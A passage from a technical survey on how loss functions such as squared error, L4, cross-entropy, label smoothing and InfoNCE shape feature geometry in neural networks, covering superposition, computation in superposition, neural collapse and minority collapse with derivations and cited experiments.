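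Adding a bias to the readout acts like adding a hidden dimension that always holds the value 1. When one feature is active at a time, the bias lowers the minimum error to $(T-D-1)/T$, unless the encoder already preserves a constant. In the running example, the error falls to zero for the triangle and for the dropped feature, which the readout can recover as $1-h_1-h_2$. It stays at 1/3 for the shared direction, where $h_1+h_2$ already equals 1 on every input. The effect is small in larger networks. For example, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, a bias lowers the minimum from 0.50 to 0.49. If the features are independent rather than active one at a time, the bias only accounts for their averages, and the three encoders again have the same error.

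If the three features are active on 40%, 40% and 20% of inputs, the minimum squared error without a bias is 0.20, when the network drops the rarest feature. The error is 0.27 when the rarest feature shares a direction with one of the others, and 0.30 for the triangle. A network trained on squared error with a linear readout therefore drops rare features first, even if they are the ones someone inspecting it most wants to find.

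### When sharing pays under squared error

A nonlinear network can break the tie in favour of sharing without any change to the loss. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that computes a sum of squares. The target is a single number, $y=\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network squares its hidden values and adds them up, but it has fewer hidden values than there are features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their *kurtosis* $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$ measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

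$$(k-1)\sum_i\big(\|w_i\|^2-v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

This has the same two parts as before, but the kurtosis multiplies only the feature benefit. A high kurtosis therefore makes interference relatively cheap.

The threshold comes from asking how much the loss falls when a feature gets a little more capacity $C_i$, its share of a dimension. If the length of each direction is chosen optimally, the rate is

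$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^2$$

When $k>3$, the denominator grows with $C_i$, so each additional unit of capacity brings a smaller return than the last. The best allocation spreads capacity over several features, and three equally important features in two dimensions get 2/3 each. When $k<3$, returns increase, and every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. When $k=3$, returns are constant, and any division of the full capacity among equally important features is optimal, as with the linear readout.

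Sparsity raises the kurtosis: a feature that is active with probability $p$ has $1/p$ times the kurtosis of its values when active. If those values are uniformly distributed around zero, the feature's kurtosis is $1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than 60% of the time and reaches 36 at 5%. Importance still matters when the kurtosis $k$ is above 3. Features with $v_i$ above a cutoff $\lambda$ get a whole dimension, and those below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get none. At a kurtosis of 36, the lower cutoff is about 6% of the upper one, so features of very different importance can share dimensions.

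The number 3 is specific to this quadratic network with independent features. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squares with ReLU or GELU (a smoother version of ReLU), they found the same general pattern, with an abrupt switch at mild sparsity and gradual sharing when features were rarer.

### Four losses side by side

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Linda and Phil warn that squared error is an unusually bad choice for producing superposition in a toy model. Linda had been training networks to store more small circuits than they had neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, she expected a compromise between reducing the noise and keeping the circuits distinguishable, but the networks spread each circuit over close to the minimum number of neurons, apparently with no pressure to maintain superposition. This would make sense if the loss were the same whether or not circuits shared neurons,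 since even a slight disadvantage to sharing would then decide the outcome.

To compare losses directly, they trained networks with a linear encoder, a separate linear readout and no bias. The networks stored three, four or five features in two dimensions with one feature active, or five features with two active. Linda and Phil trained each case five times with each of four losses, 80 networks in all, and plotted the feature directions:

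| Loss | Arrangements with one active feature |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | No consistent pattern, and often nearly identical directions |
| L4 | Spread out, avoiding positive and negative overlaps equally |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Superposition with three features, but with four or five only two roughly perpendicular directions |
| Softmax cross-entropy | The clearest superposition |

Linda suggests that sigmoid cross-entropy fails on larger sets because it penalizes positive interference especially heavily, but she was still surprised that it didn't do better. Softmax cross-entropy assumes a single correct answer, so it suits only cases with one active feature. With two active features, none of the losses produced a clean pattern.

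L4 loss and a ReLU readout can both produce superposition, but they favour different arrangements of features. Suppose there are four features in two dimensions, with one active at a time. Arranging them as two opposite pairs gives zero loss with a ReLU readout and squared error. With a linear readout and L4, the same arrangement gives a loss of 0.125, because the wrong output in each pair is −1/2 and L4 penalises it as much as +1/2. Four directions spaced 45° apart give a loss of only 0.087. Switching from a ReLU readout with squared error to a linear readout with L4 should therefore make the opposite pairs disappear.

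The experiment is small, and Linda and Phil judged the arrangements by eye. They consider their mathematics stronger evidence, but describe it as incomplete. They checked that the tie holds for a triangle and for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions). They suspected that, when one feature is active, it holds for every encoder that uses all its neurons, and the projection argument above confirms this. The tie doesn't extend to two active features if there is no bias. In that case, with five features in two dimensions, the minimum squared error is 0.9 if each feature goes to one of the two neurons and 1.4 for a pentagon. The pentagon's directions sum to zero, so it discards the total number of active features, which the readout could have used. Linda and Phil note that squared error doesn't always prevent superposition, since a network may keep an overlapping arrangement from its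 random initialization.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Computing with features is harder than storing them, and the choice between squared error and L4 also mattered for *computation in superposition*, where a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) trained a network to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. A fixed random embedding first mapped the inputs into 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried them around the neurons to the output, so the full target was $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

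The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06 and appeared to treat all the functions alike. Braun and colleagues called this *compressed computation* and avoided equating it with computation in superposition, because they suspected it depended less on sparsity.

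Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random embedding. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, and a typical overlap is about 0.03. The residual connection therefore mixed a little of every input into every output, and the neurons had to correct for it. Their effective target was

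$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ is a matrix of these small overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Random mixing matrices restored the advantage, which grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it on the clean target, so the mixing had not merely helped training to find a better solution.

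The projection argument suggests why the extra task reduces the error. Without $M$, every direction in the space of inputs matters equally, and 50 neurons can cover only half of them. Mixing makes some directions matter more than others, and the neurons can cover those. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 most important directions of $I+M$. Weights they constructed from $M$ alone also beat the simple baseline, but not the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs without error bars.

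In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested losses that penalize outlier errors more, as a commenter on the team's June 2025 post about these results had suggested. They removed the residual connection, which set $M$ to zero, made each input active 2% of the time and varied only the power of the error. With squared error, the network computed only half the functions, and the coefficient of variation of the error across features was 0.999. With powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 over ten random seeds. Raising the power from 2 to 2.5 was therefore enough to spread the error almost evenly across features.

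Networks trained with squared error probably learn half the functions because two active inputs can interfere with each other in a shared neuron. If one input is positive and the other negative, they partly cancel before the ReLU. A neuron with only one function avoids this interference. When a single input is active, many ways of sharing neurons do equally well under squared error, so the occasional interference between two active inputs can determine which arrangement the network learns.

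### The code inside the L4 network

The L4 network gives each input a *codeword*, a small set of neurons that respond to it. The encoder weights cluster near 0.34 and −0.02, so each neuron is effectively either in a given codeword or out of it. Each codeword contains five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. Every neuron is therefore polysemantic, but someone who knows the codewords can still identify the active input.

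Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output became the one for the second input. Which neurons are active therefore determines the answer, and their exact values matter much less.

The readout is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, with a cosine of 0.996 between the two matrices, but replacing it with the pseudoinverse raised the L4 loss by 15%. A network built from only the codewords and three numbers (the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the readout) matches the trained loss to within 13%. Computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gives 28 times the trained loss. Hand-designed codes did about as well as the trained one if the overlaps between codewords were kept small.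 Without that step, their loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained value, which makes sense because the worst interference dominates the L4 loss.

The outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 where a ReLU has a slope of 1. This is because reducing the correct output also reduces the false signals on the others, which is also why the triangle's best readout gave 2/3 instead of 1.

Spreading the error has a cost that the coefficient of variation doesn't show. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plotted each feature's error on inputs where that feature was positive, which leaves out the small false signals on inactive outputs. The projection argument gives a rough total. For a single input of value 1 and a readout that is exactly a scaled pseudoinverse, the summed squared error is about

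$$1 - 2(0.81) + \frac{0.81^2}{0.5} \approx 0.69$$

compared with 0.5 for a network that computes half the functions perfectly. By this estimate, L4 avoids large errors on any one function by accepting about 40% more squared error overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the application can tolerate many faint false signals.

The result also held in a network ten times larger, with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, where the coefficient of variation was 0.06. It was weaker when the embedding had only 50 dimensions, where the coefficient rose to 0.20. In both cases, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only the spread of the error, not the code itself. They haven't fully explained the individual encoder weights. All of their networks have a single hidden layer, so it is an open question whether L4 would produce anything similar in a deep network.

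### Scoring only the active feature

Another way to get more features into a linear network is to ignore false signals. Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the ReLU from Elhage and colleagues' network and scored only one target feature $t$ on each input, with the loss $(x'_t-x_t)^2$. They stored 100 features in two dimensions. The target had a value between 0 and 1, and each of the other features, which served as background, was present with probability 0.95 at a value of at most 0.1. When they activated each feature alone after training, the correct output was the largest for 31 of the 100. When they trained without background features, getting more than 50 correct was fairly easy.

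These counts are only weak evidence of what the loss rewards. In the running example, all three features could share one direction of length 1 with zero loss, because nothing penalizes the two false signals. Without background features, the loss on a target depends only on the length of its direction and its bias. Training then never rotates the directions, and they stay spread out only because they started at random. Background features disturb the target's output, which creates some pressure to spread out, but much less than a penalty on every wrong output would.

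A commenter who had tried almost the same loss at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that it makes the task unrealistically easy. In the commenter's view, the difficulty for a network is both storing features and reading them with little interference. Another reader called the restriction to the target "cheating", since neighbouring features would activate each other. Roe agreed that the experiment depends on selecting the target, but replied that real networks may have effective ways of handling a lot of interference. A ReLU is one such way, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read the features directly, because a detector for one of 100 directions in a plane also responds strongly to its neighbours.

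Roe and Goldstein compare their loss to cross-entropy, which also uses only the probability of the correct answer. The comparison is incomplete, because softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, so a high score for a wrong answer still raises the loss.

### Features that occur together

The tie under squared error depends on the features being equally frequent and unrelated. Real features are correlated, and this changes which overlaps are harmful. Suppose that features 2 and 3 in the running example always occur together. If they share a direction, the readout gives exactly the right answer, 0, 1, 1.

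Prieto and colleagues studied this effect with their Wikipedia word network, which used squared error, a ReLU output and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For a linear network, keeping the top $m$ principal components of the data minimizes squared error. If the data vary along no more than $m$ directions, reconstruction is perfect and the interference on feature $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j = (1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i$$

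The interference is then proportional to the feature and supplies the part of the signal that the feature's own direction lacks. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Word data satisfy the condition only approximately, so the ReLU must also remove the remaining interference.

Constructive interference also works with smaller weights. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In the principal-component solution, they add up to only $m$. Weight decay and narrow hidden layers therefore favour that solution. In the word network, clusters of related words appeared with 200 hidden dimensions and faded by 800, but reappeared with weight decay. The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in language models. Prieto and colleagues found the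 same circle by applying principal component analysis directly to the month words in the data.

In a controlled test with 12 features correlated in a ring, the learned geometry depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than six, the ReLU network learned the same circular arrangement as a linear one. With six to ten, it stored the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it stored them all in perpendicular directions. The loss was squared error throughout, so attributing a circle or cluster to the loss requires a comparison between losses at the same width, on the same data and with the same weight decay.

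Constructive interference also limits what we can conclude from inspecting a direction. In a passage that mentions December but not Christmas, the overlap between the two words' directions pushes the output for "Christmas" towards a false positive, and the network depends on the other words or the ReLU to correct it.

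## Cross-entropy in classifiers and neural collapse

With a linear readout, squared error penalizes a score of −0.5 for a wrong answer exactly as much as a score of +0.5. Softmax cross-entropy doesn't. If we divide the softmax through by the correct answer's term, the loss becomes

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{-(z_c-z_j)}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the margins $z_c - z_j$ between the correct answer's logit and the others, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Pushing a wrong answer's logit below zero widens its margin, so negative overlap between two directions lowers the loss. Because the loss exponentiates the negative margins, the wrong answer with the smallest margin matters most. Wrong answers with margins of 2 and 6 add 0.135 and 0.002 to the sum inside the loss's logarithm.

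In the running example, lengthen the vectors so that each stored feature gives its own answer a logit of 3, and leave out the bias:

| Arrangement | Logits, feature 1 active | Logits, feature 2 active | Logits, feature 3 active | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 3, −1.5 | −1.5, −1.5, 3 | 0.02 |
| One alone, two opposite | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, −3 | 0, −3, 3 | 0.07 |
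| Two kept, one dropped | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 |
| Two sharing a direction | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 3 | 0.51 |

Every margin in the triangle is 4.5, so the loss on each input is $\log(1+2e^{-4.5}) \approx 0.02$. If the network drops feature 3, the loss is 0.09 for each of the other two features and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for feature 3, the same as a blind guess. Under squared error, with the best linear readout and no bias, the triangle, the dropped feature and the shared direction all had a loss of 1/3. Cross-entropy separates the triangle from the other two by a factor of about twenty. This fits Linda and Phil's finding that cross-entropy produced the clearest superposition when one feature was active.

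A bias in favour of answer 3 would reduce the loss caused by dropping feature 3 to about 0.28. It can't do the same when features 2 and 3 share a direction, because they then produce the same $h$, so their average loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ however long the vectors are.

### Why the vectors keep growing

Once the correct class has the largest logit, lengthening the vectors always lowers cross-entropy. Doubling the triangle's logits, for example, reduces its loss from 0.02 to 0.0002. Weight decay stops the growth when further lengthening would raise the penalty more than it lowers the loss.

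The alternative is to normalize the vectors to a fixed length. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, compared the two options for 100 classes in two dimensions, optimizing the representations directly instead of training a network to produce them. Without normalization, the average loss was 1.63 and the accuracy was 49.9%. With vectors of length 1, the loss was 3.84 and the accuracy was 100%. The unit vectors spread evenly around the circle, so the correct answer always had the highest logit. But no logit could exceed 1, and this limit keeps the loss at 3.84 for 100 evenly spaced directions. A lower cross-entropy therefore doesn't always mean better-separated classes, and comparing the losses of two networks is misleading if only one normalizes.

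### Neural collapse in trained networks

Papyan and colleagues looked for a common geometry in image classifiers trained with cross-entropy. They trained 480 models, using three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, from handwritten digits to the 1,000-class ImageNet. Each dataset had the same number of images in every class. They used weight decay but no data augmentation. For each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the model with the lowest test error.

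Training ran for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the data), well beyond the point where the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly. In this terminal phase, four things happened together:

1. The representations of each class shrank towards their mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with every cosine near $-1/(K-1)$.
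3. Each readout vector lined up with its own centred class mean.
4. The network's answer increasingly matched the class with the nearest mean.

The second property describes a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. For three classes it is the triangle from the running example, and for four it is a regular tetrahedron.

The last two properties largely follow from the first two, so they are not independent evidence. Earlier work had shown that if the representations are fixed and a linear readout can separate them, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the readout towards the classifier with the widest margin. Papyan and colleagues proved that when each class's representations sit at one corner of a simplex, this classifier's vectors point at the same corners, and it always picks the class whose corner is nearest.

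Test accuracy usually improved during the terminal phase, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet it fell by 1.0 points for ResNet and 2.7 for DenseNet.

### Deriving the simplex

The *unconstrained features model* explains why a simplex should appear. It treats the last-layer representations as free variables, because a large enough network can give its training inputs almost any representations. Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ examples each, $N = nK$ examples in total, and no bias. We want to find the lowest average cross-entropy that vectors of a given length can reach.

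Start with one example of class $k$. Let $\Delta$ be its average margin, the correct logit minus the mean of the wrong ones. The average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average, so

$$L \;\geq\; \log\big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta}\big)$$

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) uses this lower bound for cross-entropy. The bound is exact when the logits for the incorrect classes are all equal.

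Because the bound is convex in $\Delta$, the average loss over all examples is at least the bound evaluated at the average margin $\bar\Delta$, with equality only if every example has the same margin.

Next, express the margin in terms of vectors. Each logit is $z_j = u_j\cdot h$, and if $\bar u$ is the mean of the readout vectors,

$$\Delta = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(u_k-\bar u)\cdot h$$

Let $A$ be the mean squared length of the readout vectors and $B$ that of the representations. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product by the lengths of the vectors, then gives

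$$\bar\Delta \;\leq\; \frac{K}{K-1}\sqrt{AB}$$

Reaching this limit requires the readout vectors to sum to zero and every representation of class $k$ to be the same positive multiple of $u_k$. All examples of a class then have the same representation, which points in the same direction as the class's readout vector. These are the first and third properties of neural collapse.

The angles follow from the other two conditions. Equal margins require readout vectors of equal length, and equal wrong logits require the same inner product $c$ between every pair. Since the vectors sum to zero,

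$$0 = u_k\cdot\sum_j u_j = A+(K-1)\,c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \cos(u_j,u_k) = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Weight decay penalizes only the squared lengths, and the simplex is the best arrangement at whatever lengths result, provided that the layer has at least $K-1$ dimensions. The angle between two classes is 120° for 3 classes, 96.4° for 10 and 90.06° for 1,000, so with many classes the directions are almost perpendicular.

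Zhou and colleagues also show that gradient descent should be able to find this optimum. If the layer has more dimensions than there are classes and the loss is a convex function of the logits, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction. This result is for the simplified model, and a real network's layers may impose further limits.

In a standard ResNet, the last hidden layer averages the outputs of a ReLU, so none of its coordinates is negative and no two representations can have a negative inner product. The angle between two raw class means is therefore at most 90 degrees, and the simplex appears only after subtracting the overall mean, as Papyan and colleagues do before they measure the angles.

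The derivation also shows why differences between images of the same class disappear. These differences take up length without improving the average margin, so removing them leaves more length for separating the classes. In the collapsed state, the last layer encodes only a training image's label.

### Other losses with the same optimum

Two popular variants of cross-entropy change how much each example affects training. *Label smoothing* replaces the target of 1 with $1-\delta+\delta/K$ and each target of 0 with $\delta/K$, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05. *Focal loss* multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_c)^\gamma$, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

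Zhou and colleagues proved that both losses have the same optimal geometry as cross-entropy. Their proof covers any loss with a lower bound that depends only on the average margin and equals the loss when the wrong logits are all equal. The sum of that bound and the weight penalty must also be minimized at a single margin. A contrastive loss that uses class labels can also lead to a simplex.

The variants do differ in how long the vectors become. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solved the unconstrained model for both losses. Suppose the weight penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_U\sum_k\|u_k\|^2$ on the readout and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_H\sum\|h\|^2$ on the representations. At the optimum, each wrong answer has the probability

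$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{K},\qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{KN\lambda_U\lambda_H}$$

With ten classes, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no smoothing, the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 6.9. Smoothing with $\delta = 0.05$ reduces this gap to 5.1. As weight decay goes to zero, the gap grows without limit if there is no smoothing, but levels off at about 5.3 with $\delta = 0.05$. If $\varepsilon+\delta$ reaches 1, the best solution sets every vector to zero, so the network learns nothing.

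Squared error needs a separate argument, and the result depends on whether the readout has a bias. Listed class by class, the targets form the identity matrix. Without a bias, the shortest vectors that produce this matrix are perpendicular class means, with each readout vector pointing along its own class's mean. Weight decay makes the outputs slightly smaller but does not change the angles. A bias can supply the average target of $1/K$, so the vectors only have to produce $I-\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Up to scale, this is the Gram matrix of a simplex. *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (Han, Papyan and Donoho, 2022) likewise describes the best bias as subtracting the overall mean from both the representations and the targets.

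With a bias, both the triangle and the dropped feature in the running example can reach zero squared error, but even slight weight decay favours the triangle because its smallest possible penalty is lower. That minimum depends only on the square root of the summed squared lengths of the class means, multiplied by the same quantity for the readout vectors. The product is 2 for the triangle and 2.8 for the dropped feature, where one class mean is at the origin.

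| Loss | Best class means | Logits without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Simplex | Grow without limit |
| Focal loss | Simplex | Grow without limit |
| Label smoothing | Simplex | Finite |
| Squared error, no bias | Perpendicular | Finite |
| Squared error with bias | Simplex | Finite |

Since centring hides the difference between perpendicular class means and a simplex, comparing these losses requires the uncentred means.

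### Are all losses equal?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared error produce largely identical features on training data. They tested this by training WideResNets (ResNets with wider layers) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. After 800 epochs, the widest network showed only small deviations from neural collapse and nearly the same test accuracy with all four losses.

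Zhou and colleagues' conclusion requires balanced classes, a large network and training to convergence. In narrower networks or shorter runs, the losses gave noticeably different accuracies, which they attribute to training that stops before reaching the shared optimum. They also limit their claim to ordinary test accuracy, leaving aside robustness and feature transfer to other tasks. The result is a reason not to expect label smoothing or focal loss to produce a different final geometry, but it doesn't show that the networks people train in practice are interchangeable.

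Guo and colleagues trained ResNets for 800 epochs on three image datasets. Classes shrank and spread out faster with label smoothing than with cross-entropy, and they ended up tighter and closer to a simplex. Even when classes had shrunk by the same amount under both losses, they were closer to a simplex with label smoothing.

Suppose a network with three classes assigns the correct class a probability of 0.90. Cross-entropy is the same whether the other two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.05 or 0.09 and 0.01. With label smoothing at $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is 0.017 higher for the uneven pair, so it pushes directly towards the equal logits for incorrect classes that a simplex requires. Cross-entropy pushes towards them only indirectly, through the limit on the vectors' length. Guo and colleagues also proved that the loss surface near the optimum curves more evenly across directions under label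 smoothing than under cross-entropy, which should help gradient descent converge faster.

Han and colleagues split squared error into three parts. One falls as each class contracts around its mean, another falls as the class means approach a simplex, and the third measures how far the readout is from the best one for the current representations. Across three architectures and five datasets, the third part soon became negligible. The simplex part fell fastest, so the networks first spread the class means out and then compressed each class around its mean. The study left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes, because squared error needs additional rescaling on those datasets.

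Training can take a long time to reach the optimum. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with cross-entropy. The network classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but after 600 epochs its within-class scatter was still above 7.6% of the between-class scatter. In the main experiments, Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs, and this ratio typically fell below 1% about 100 epochs later. The average length of a representation shrank from 27 to about 1 over the whole run.

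Weight decay affected how quickly collapse happened, and the highest setting prevented it. The scatter fell below 1% after 380 epochs of training with a weight decay of $10^{-5}$, and after about 290 with $5\times10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. With $5\times10^{-4}$ it stalled at about 3%. Papyan and colleagues used that value on most of their datasets and saw collapse, but with a different optimizer and larger networks, so the cutoff isn't the same for every training setup.

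Rupa also multiplied the representations by 0.3 or by 3 before switching to squared error. Their average length returned to the same value in both cases. This suggests that the loss and weight decay determine the final length in a given network, whatever the length was at the switch.

### Rare classes

The derivation gave every class equal weight, which is correct only if the classes are equally common. Suppose two rare classes have $n_r$ examples each and share a class mean and a readout vector, like features 2 and 3 in the arrangement with a shared direction. The network could separate them by giving their readout vectors components $a$ and $-a$ along a new direction, and their representations components $b$ and $-b$ along it.

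For each rare example, the correct logit rises by $ab$ and its twin's falls by $ab$. The two answers had equal probabilities before, so this lowers the cross-entropy by at most $ab$. Averaged over all $N$ examples, the gain is at most $2n_r ab/N$. The additional weight penalty is $\lambda_U a^2+\lambda_H n_r b^2$, which is at least $2ab\sqrt{\lambda_U\lambda_H n_r}$. Separating the classes therefore pays only if

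$$\frac{\sqrt{n_r}}{N} \;>\; \sqrt{\lambda_U\lambda_H}$$

In the same dataset, two classes with 50 examples each merge at a tenth of the weight decay that would merge two classes with 5,000 each. Researchers call this *minority collapse*. Rare features are also lost first under squared error with a linear readout, but there the cause is too few dimensions. Under cross-entropy with weight decay, rare classes can merge even when the layer has plenty of unused dimensions, so widening the layer wouldn't help. One remedy is weaker weight decay. Another is to fix the readout vectors as a simplex before training, which Yaras and colleagues note has improved test performance on imbalanced data.

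### More classes than a simplex can hold

A layer with $m$ dimensions can hold a simplex of at most $m+1$ classes. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, worked out what replaces the simplex when there are between $m+2$ and $2m$ classes. They assume vectors of length 1, no bias, and logits divided by a temperature $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the wrong class with the highest logit completely dominates the loss, and minimizing cross-entropy becomes equivalent to maximizing the smallest margin.

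In this range, they proved that a set of readout vectors is optimal exactly when no two of them have a positive inner product. Each representation must again lie along its own readout vector. The simplest examples come from the orthoplex, the $2m$ points at the two ends of every axis. Any selection of enough of these points works. For four classes in two dimensions, this gives two opposite pairs, the same arrangement that squared error favours with a ReLU on the output.

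Several different shapes can satisfy the condition. Six classes in four dimensions could form a tetrahedron in three dimensions and an opposite pair along the fourth, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. Alcala and colleagues show that cross-entropy favours one large simplex and a set of opposite pairs at low temperatures, and simplices of nearly equal size at high temperatures. The differences in loss are small, so a network's initialization or the similarities between its classes could easily decide which shape it learns. In the six-class example, the two triangles have a loss of 0.936 at $\tau = 1$, compared with 0.937 for the tetrahedron and pair. At $\tau = 0.2$, the loss is 0.021 for the triangles and 0.020 for the tetrahedron and pair.

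With more than $2m$ classes, at least one pair must have a positive overlap. The best arrangement in two dimensions is still a regular polygon, but there is no general description for higher dimensions. Language models have far more than $2m$ classes.

### Tasks with their own geometry

The unconstrained model treats the classes as unrelated labels. In some tasks the classes are related, and a network may then learn a different shape even when it has enough dimensions for a simplex. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studied networks that add two numbers modulo 97, so that the answer wraps around to 0 after 96. A simplex for the 97 possible answers would need 96 dimensions, but the trained network placed both its readout vectors and its representations of the input numbers around circles in two dimensions.

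When the readout vectors lie in a plane, training can flatten the representations in earlier layers into that plane too. The gradient on a representation is a sum of readout vectors, so the loss can only move representations within the plane, while weight decay shrinks their other components. Tan and colleagues argue that the readout becomes organized first, followed by the representations of the numbers. Within the plane, cross-entropy favours evenly spaced directions, and the rule for adding numbers determines their order around the circle.

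It is harder to explain why the readout should become flat. Tan and colleagues compare the circle and the simplex using vectors of length 1 at a temperature of 1. The circle's cross-entropy is about 0.24 higher, but its matrix of readout vectors has a much smaller nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), 13.9 compared with 96.5. If this norm is the penalty, the circle has the lower total of cross-entropy and penalty once the penalty's coefficient exceeds about 0.003. The required coefficient falls in proportion to $1/K$ as the number of classes, $K$, grows.

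This comparison depends partly on the penalty. Weight decay becomes a nuclear norm when it acts on two matrices whose product is the readout. When it is applied directly to the readout vectors and the representations, it depends only on their lengths. These are the same for both shapes, so the comparison then favours the simplex. The argument therefore needs some additional pressure towards few dimensions, which other work on deep networks supports.

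The second is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the cross-entropy is about 3.6 for the simplex and 3.8 for the circle, not far below the 4.6 that random guessing gives. Neighbouring directions on the circle are less than 4° apart, so reducing the loss to 0.1 would require logits about 1,400 times as large, compared with about 7 times as large for the simplex. The coefficient of 0.003 therefore doesn't apply to a network whose loss is close to zero. The observed circle is good evidence that a task can make a network depart from the simplex, but the explanation in terms of loss is incomplete.

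### Is neural collapse a kind of superposition?

The triangle has appeared both in superposition, as the best way to store three features in two dimensions, and in neural collapse, as the collapsed state of a three-class classifier. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare the mathematical models of the two and regard them as distinct despite the similarities. They don't argue the point at length, but a difference between the models supports it. In the model of superposition, several features can be active at once, and the network has to recover all of them from one vector. In the model of neural collapse, each input has exactly one label, and the representations can take whatever values minimize the loss.

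In ordinary neural collapse, the class directions form a simplex because negative overlap between them widens the margins. They don't overlap for lack of space, as features in superposition do. Ten classes in a layer of 512 dimensions could have perpendicular directions that span only ten of those dimensions.

Another result from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows that a simplex has little in common with crowded storage. They calculate how many on-or-off features can be active at once with a ReLU readout still guaranteed to identify the correct set. For a simplex of $K$ directions, the number is $K-1$. In the triangle, for example, any two features can be active together, and only the combination of all three fails. For 50 equally overlapping directions in 25 dimensions, the guarantee holds for only up to three active features.

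The distinction between neural collapse and superposition weakens when there are more classes than the layer has dimensions. A collapsed classifier with six classes in four dimensions has more recoverable features than dimensions, so it meets the definition of superposition, even though only one class is active at a time.

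## Contrastive and other self-supervised losses

A contrastive loss compares representations with one another instead of with readout vectors, so it can work with or without labels. In *self-supervised* training, which uses no labels, the signal comes from knowing which inputs belong together.

### InfoNCE term by term

The usual name for the contrastive loss in the opening section is *InfoNCE*:

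$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

The *positive pair* $h$ and $h^+$ usually comes from two random *augmentations* of the same image, such as a crop and a colour change. The $M$ *negatives* $h^-_j$ usually come from other images in the same batch.

Using cosine similarity for $s$ is equivalent to placing every representation on a sphere of radius 1. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that the network then can't sharpen the softmax just by lengthening its vectors.

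On the sphere, the network can't drop a feature by giving it a zero vector. In the running example, treat each feature as an image whose two views have the same representation, with the other two features as its negatives. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, the losses are:

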